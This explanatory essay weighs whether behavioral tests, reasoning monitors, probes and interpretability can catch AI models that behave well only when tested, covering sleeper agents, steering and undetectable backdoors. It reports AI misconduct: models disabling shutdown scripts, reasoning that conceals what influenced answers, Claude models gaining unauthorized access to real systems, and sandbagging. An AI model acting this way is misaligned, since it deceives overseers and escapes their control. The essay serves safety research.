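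Comparing a model with an earlier version does little to show whether it behaves well only when tested. If both versions behave well on the tests, comparing their outputs reveals nothing. If the newer one behaves better, the cause could be improved training or awareness of being evaluated. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the hacking incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about which of these causes explains why newer models behaved better. Repeating the same tests can't settle this, since both explanations predict the same results.

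Comparing a model with an earlier version is more useful when the investigator also varies the situation. The Fable experiment did this by adding a sentence about testing and comparing its effect on two versions. The investigator can also compare the versions' activations, so the description doesn't rest on outputs alone. Both comparisons require an earlier version without the flaw.

### Reading the written reasoning

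A conditional model that reasons in writing can pass for the consistent model only if both its reasoning and its answers match. Reading the reasoning is still a check on outputs, but it makes a perfect match less likely. Some of the sleeper agents would have failed this check because they wrote out plans to deceive their developers. But Hubinger and colleagues trained other models to give the same answers without the written reasoning, and their conditional behavior still persisted.

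The method works only while models write down the reasoning that matters. Developers who rely on it must also avoid penalizing suspicious reasoning in training, because a model could learn not to write it down. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers were among those who in 2025 called this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI measured how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals. Astra performed a task, and a monitor model then answered a question about what Astra had done. In some tasks, for example, the researchers added a hint and the monitor had to decide whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it correctly clears:

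g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

A monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes none, and leaves out evidence the monitor needs. In several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length from both models.

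It remained in others. Adding a patient's opinion to a medical question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that sounded independent of that opinion. This resembles Claude's claim to have carried the 1. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, whereas Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate.

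Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. In two kinds of task, this was because Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them. In another, Astra was worse at hiding a leak. Monitors with access to everything generally did worse.

Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. UK AISI's results suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. But the more a model can do without written reasoning, the less it has to write down, and the easier it becomes for a model that behaves well only when tested to look like one that always behaves well.

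This also affects measurements of evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models do. It also writes that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and does not always put it into words. If a later model mentioned tests less often, it might be recognizing fewer of them or writing less about them, and researchers could not tell which from the text alone.

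### Whether looking inside escapes the argument

White-box access provides evidence beyond test outputs. Two models that behave differently on some input must differ in their weights or in the program that runs them, so inspecting these could in principle reveal the difference. Activations recorded during tests may not reveal it, because they also depend on the input.

If a model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, such as the year 2024, its activations may contain nothing unusual on tests without the trigger. A model that behaves well because it recognizes tests is easier to catch in one respect, since the recognition is active during every test it passes. But a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested may recognize the same tests. The two models can differ only in whether the recognition affects their choices, and finding that out requires intervening on the recognition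 or explaining the steps between it and the choice.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes such an intervention. Researchers looked for features whose response to the model's safety tests had grown stronger over training, and found that several of them concerned fake or suspicious content. They then suppressed representations of this kind while the model took the tests. Sonnet 4.5 less often mentioned that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often, although Anthropic judged that it still compared well with earlier models. Some of its good behavior in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognizing that they were tests.

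Suppression can be written as

h′ = h − s·L·v/‖v‖

where h is an activation, v is the average difference between activations on prompts that mention a test and on matched prompts that don't, L is the length of a typical activation and s is the strength. Too large an s damages the model, and a damaged model may misbehave for that reason alone. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect with that of an equally long vector in a random direction.

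In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a model whose behavior in deployment they knew. They had trained it to add type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds, to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. They took v from the model before this training, so that v could not simply encode the planted habit. Suppressing this direction made the trained model write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt clearly indicated an evaluation. An auditor who had seen only the ordinary test results would have wrongly expected type hints in deployment.

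Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how steering affects Claude Opus 4.6's recognition that it is being tested. On six evaluations, steering with a strength of 0.1 toward the test direction made unspoken awareness more common, and steering away from it made it less common. In the model's original audit, six of nine alignment evaluations had shown almost no spoken or unspoken awareness, so there was little to suppress. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic's use of similar methods on Claude Mythos Preview.

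This is the best answer so far to the argument, and it needs only part of a mechanistic account, namely that a particular representation affects a particular choice. But if the model behaves just as well after the suppression, either it may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or v may have missed the representation the model uses to recognize tests. Suppressing the idea of a test would also have no effect on a sleeper agent that is triggered by a date.

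### Probes on the sleeper agents

For sleeper agents, simple probes worked remarkably well. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, did not use any examples of the models' bad behavior. They gave a sleeper agent a short exchange in which it is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two activations was the probe's direction:

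w = h(yes) − h(no)

They then calculated w · h for new prompts, just before the model answered. The score separated prompts on which the model was about to misbehave from the rest with an AUC above 0.99, without any information about the trigger.

The probe scored high on prompts that contained the trigger, but it would have had nothing to detect on a test set without the trigger. It therefore works as a monitor during use and has the same drawback of warning late. The warning would still come before the model's answer, which gives a developer time to block the answer.

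Planted triggers may also be atypical. The researchers trained these models on many examples in which one clear cue switched on one behavior, which may have created an unusually prominent internal switch. One reason to suspect this is that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the same probes might not work on a model that became deceptive through ordinary training. Such a model might combine many weak clues about its situation and not represent its behavior as dangerous.

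The broader record is mixed. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* reports that deception has caused both black-box and white-box auditing methods to produce confident but wrong conclusions.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

A dishonest trainer can give a network a backdoor, a hidden way to change its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that even complete access to the network does not guarantee that the backdoor can be detected.

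- For any type of network, the trainer can plant a backdoor such that nobody with only black-box access can feasibly find an input on which the altered network differs from the original.
- For certain simple types of network, the trainer can plant one such that no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data.

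The black-box result strengthens the original argument, which assumed a fixed set of tests, by showing that testers still fail when they can choose each input based on earlier outputs. The white-box result shows that the difference can exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The white-box proof does not cover transformers, and it concerns a trainer who deliberately uses cryptography to hide something. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training is unlikely to be hidden this well, because no one set out to hide it. The theorem rules out a method that works on every network, but a method could still work on the networks developers actually train.

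An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that, for some simple kinds of task, a defender can weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. Similarly, further training restored Cedar's hidden abilities at the end of the sandbagging game.

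## Whether safety needs a full account of the mechanism

The backdoor proofs rule out an inspection method that works on every network, but researchers could still hope to explain the particular networks that developers train. This was long the main goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal parts. Its researchers now disagree about whether a full explanation is possible and whether safety depends on one.

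### The case for full understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traces many of AI's risks to developers not understanding how their own models work. Without that understanding, he argues, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behavior and so struggle to rule it out. Talking to the model helps little if it may be deceptive. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

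Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes a more demanding case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement of personal opinion. Gao wants researchers to fully understand how networks work. Together, the two essays suggest an argument like this:

1. Before they rely on a powerful model, developers need good reason to be confident about what it will do in situations that nobody has tested.
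2. Good behavior in tests isn't enough, because models with different aims can behave the same way in tests.
3. The same weights produce the model's behavior in tests and in use, so an account of what they compute applies to both.
4. Developers can therefore be confident about untested situations only if they know the mechanism.

Although the weights stay the same, researchers usually work out what they compute by running the model on particular prompts, and the resulting account may cover only what those prompts activate. Such a partial account has some of the same weakness as a behavioral test, which is a good reason to want a full one. But the claim that safety requires a full account is too strong, because developers can also gain confidence from knowing how they trained the model, or from safeguards that limit the damage it can do.

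Gao compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's state directly, can expose many false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, like a software fix found by changing settings until the error went away. Someone who knows why the method works can better judge which changes would break it.

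Amodei's essay aims for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive and flaws that jailbreaks exploit, rather than for complete understanding. Amodei would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic was still far from even this limited goal. It had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

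Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but sees measurable progress. The GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with "Mary" has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't include the MLPs. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. But they did this by training new models that are easier to interpret, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Gao also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. The next target is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

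A commenter on Gao's essay objected that a model contains more detail than any person can keep in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't solve this, the commenter argued, because the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. A person could accept a well-supported answer without that proof, but the commenter saw little reason to call this approach ambitious.

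Another commenter replied that partial methods can ultimately achieve less than a full account. If developers use a detector to choose or train models, they may end up with models whose bad behavior the detector misses. A full account might be less prone to this failure, and it would help developers correct a problem at its source.

### Complexity and the field's record

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott consider AI models complex systems, like the weather, whose behavior comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

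Their main argument is that a short explanation of an advanced model must leave a lot out. The model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be about a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured everything that matters, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model to do the same job. A short explanation will tend to leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases where risks arise.

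The argument from size is a convincing objection to explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a researcher may want to explain only one behavior. Even if the carrying program for addition were a small part of a huge accounting system, a few lines could explain how it adds. Those lines would not show whether another part of the system later changes the sum. The argument is therefore strongest against claims that a model will never do something, because such claims depend on all its parts. The Alignment Research Center also intends its explanations to be read only by programs, and such an explanation can be as long as the model.

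Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that years of work have produced almost nothing of practical use. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when some of the model's layers were set to random values. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding components involved in one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

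*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a similar charge with cases in which interpretability led to better AI systems. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find one that set a record on a standard benchmark. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which also appear in the GPT-2 circuit, helped researchers improve a different type of network. These cases disprove the claim that the field has been useless, but the improvements were to the systems' capabilities, not their safety.

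Partial accounts of the mechanism can be useful for safety. Amodei writes that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. A partial account can show that a model represents a test as a test, or that a particular state affects a particular choice, even if most of the network remains unexplained. However, it is much weaker evidence that a problem is absent.

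Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept most of this. They recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. They point out that a real MRI scan works at a similar level, since it shows which areas of the brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They favor using white-box access but object to mechanistic accounts as the route to safety.

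### Choosing the method by the task

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that full understanding still seems far out of reach and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. It recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use the simplest method that works on it.

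One obstacle they mention is self-repair, in which backup heads in GPT-2 compensated for an ablation and so masked its effect. Another is that current models reason at length, use tools and sample each token at random, so their behavior no longer comes from a single pass through the network. Sparse autoencoders also leave errors that show no sign of disappearing.

Their main example of a useful partial account is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested. The most effective direction for suppressing it came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and researchers had not found a better one with sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the pursuit of near-complete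 understanding had been useless for this result. The increase could have come from concepts related to misbehavior contained in the direction, but Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

To avoid fooling itself, the team tests its work on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on current models that measure progress toward a goal for future models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, researchers can try to suppress that behavior in a current model.

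The team adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate without learning whether they were useful. It then tested the prediction that a probe built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly failed. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler probes and steering directions did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

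Sometimes the simplest method is black-box. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over the task, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. In later work by another group, the same change didn't stop some of OpenAI's Codex models from interfering with shutdown, so confusion may not explain every case.

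One commenter criticized the change of approach, arguing that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution, and that researchers who demand a payoff within ten years will miss such discoveries. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true and want part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. But they think too many researchers already prefer it, and they recommend checking after a set period whether the work has produced a testable result.

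Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark of such statements but fail on a careful liar. The team recommends constantly looking for such gaps, but this is hard to do for models that don't exist yet. Gao's worry about methods that work for unknown reasons applies here. Success on today's proxy task is good evidence about today's models, but researchers may not know how to check whether later models are similar enough for that evidence to apply to them.

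### Interpretability as one layer of defense

Earlier in 2025, Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* had already argued against relying on interpretability to catch deception. The usual case for relying on it is that a deceptive model can easily give the answers people want, but faking its internal states would be much harder. Nanda once accepted this argument but now considers it a double standard, because interpretability has deep flaws just as black-box methods do. Its tools miss things, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have overlooked it.

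Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either kind of method will be that reliable for AI far more capable than people. Interpretability can still add a layer of defense if its mistakes differ from those of other methods. Suppose a monitor reading a model's outputs misses 10% of deceptive acts and a probe misses half. If their misses are independent, 5% of deceptive acts get past both. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10% still do. Reaching 99.9% would take three independent layers that each miss 10%, and a model good at hiding its intentions might well evade all three.

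A commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid needing complete understanding. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, whatever it might contain. EleutherAI ran a less strict version of this test when it replaced part of a network with predictions based on written descriptions. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the small part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda added that an account of 99.9% would contain a very large number of minor rules, and nobody knows what might result from combining them.

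Experiments on model organisms may understate one advantage of internal evidence. Companies work hard to make their models' outputs sound friendly, probably much harder than researchers do with model organisms. A commercial model's outputs may therefore reveal less about it, while there has been less pressure to make its activations look good. Amodei wants to protect this advantage by treating interpretability like a hidden test set. Developers would not train a model to get good interpretability results, and would use those results only sparingly to decide how to change its training. Otherwise the tools would gradually stop being an independent check.

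### Assistants trained to understand models

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper on predictive concept decoders, wants AI systems to do most of the interpretation. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), he agrees with Gao that an efficient account has to capture how a network combines simple parts into complex ones, but thinks people may be unable to work this out by hand. He proposes training an assistant on tasks that require knowledge of the network's internal structure, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding neurons whose ablation turns a behavior off. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, and enough of both should presumably lead to a complete understanding of the network.

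People then have to get this understanding out of the assistant. One way is to make its answers depend on something people can inspect, like the short list of concepts in a predictive concept decoder. Steinhardt suggests that a later version could use logical formulas, which can express how concepts combine. Another way is to reward the assistant when its answers help a person understand the model, using a second language model in place of the person during training.

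One objection is that the assistant may learn how the model works without investigators learning it too. They would then have two models they don't understand, and would have to trust one to explain the other. Good performance also doesn't guarantee that the assistant has learned the mechanism. Llama learned to predict Qwen's reactions to edited prompts without access to Qwen's activations, so an assistant might do well on some of its training tasks by learning regularities in behavior. A reward based on a simulated person could also favor explanations that are merely easy to accept.

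Some of the assistant's claims are easy to check. If it says that ablating 12 particular neurons will stop a model from flattering users, an investigator can ablate them and see whether the flattery stops, without knowing how the assistant chose them. Steinhardt wants assistants to make testable claims for this reason. But no single experiment can confirm that a model has no hidden aim. For claims like this, people would have to rely on the assistant's record on other questions, and that record might not predict its accuracy on a model that behaves well only while being tested.

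### Disagreements about facts and about assurance

Several of these disputes are factual, though nobody can settle them yet. One is whether people, with help from AI, can explain a leading model in enough detail. The recent findings that most neurons seem readable make this look more feasible, but larger models use more neurons.

Whether safety needs a full account of the mechanism depends partly on where dangerous behavior comes from. Nanda and colleagues picture a network as having some clear structure that drives most of its behavior, along with a long tail of messy rules that they are willing to leave unexplained. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect risks to arise in the edge cases that such an account would omit. Researchers could get evidence on this by tracing real failures and checking whether they depend on the clear structure or the messy rules. Two other factual questions are whether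 different methods miss the same cases and whether lessons from current models will hold for later ones.

People who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about how much assurance is enough. Suppose everyone agrees that one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden aim and that an audit would find 70% of such aims. The chance that a new model has one and the audit misses it is then 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. That risk might be acceptable for a coding assistant whose mistakes people can undo, and unacceptable for a system that could cause a catastrophe. A better estimate of the audit's accuracy would change the 0.3%, but it wouldn't determine how much risk to accept.

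Some of the argument over "full" understanding is about this standard. Amodei calls it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works, which leaves room for partial knowledge. Nanda sees three options if highly reliable safeguards are out of reach: not building AI far more capable than people, relying on less capable AI to find better methods, or going ahead and accepting the risk. People who share all of Nanda's factual beliefs could still disagree about which option to choose.

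When people expect very capable AI to arrive affects both kinds of disagreement. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years and care most about the next two to five, because they think very capable AI could arrive by then. Someone who expects it much later has more reason to pursue full understanding, even if they agree about how hard that is.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

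On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's old agenda as fully understanding the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

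Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey attributes much of the change to safety work's greater need for interpretability. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Monitors that read only text may therefore catch less. This is a reason to look inside models whether or not anyone can explain them fully.

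Lindsey's other main reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

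So reading text was enough to find out what the models had done. But the seriousness of an incident also depends on whether the model believed its targets were real, which may not be clear from its own statements. Lindsey considers it natural to use interpretability to ask what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation drove its decision. Answering these questions about one incident doesn't require a full account of the network.

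Describing a model's activations in words has proved easier than explaining its whole computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural-language autoencoders to diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on such tools. These monitors can detect signs of misbehavior that don't appear in a model's written output, but they inherit the tools' errors.

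Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Amodei had set 2027 as the target date for reliably detecting most model problems, which was then less than a month away.
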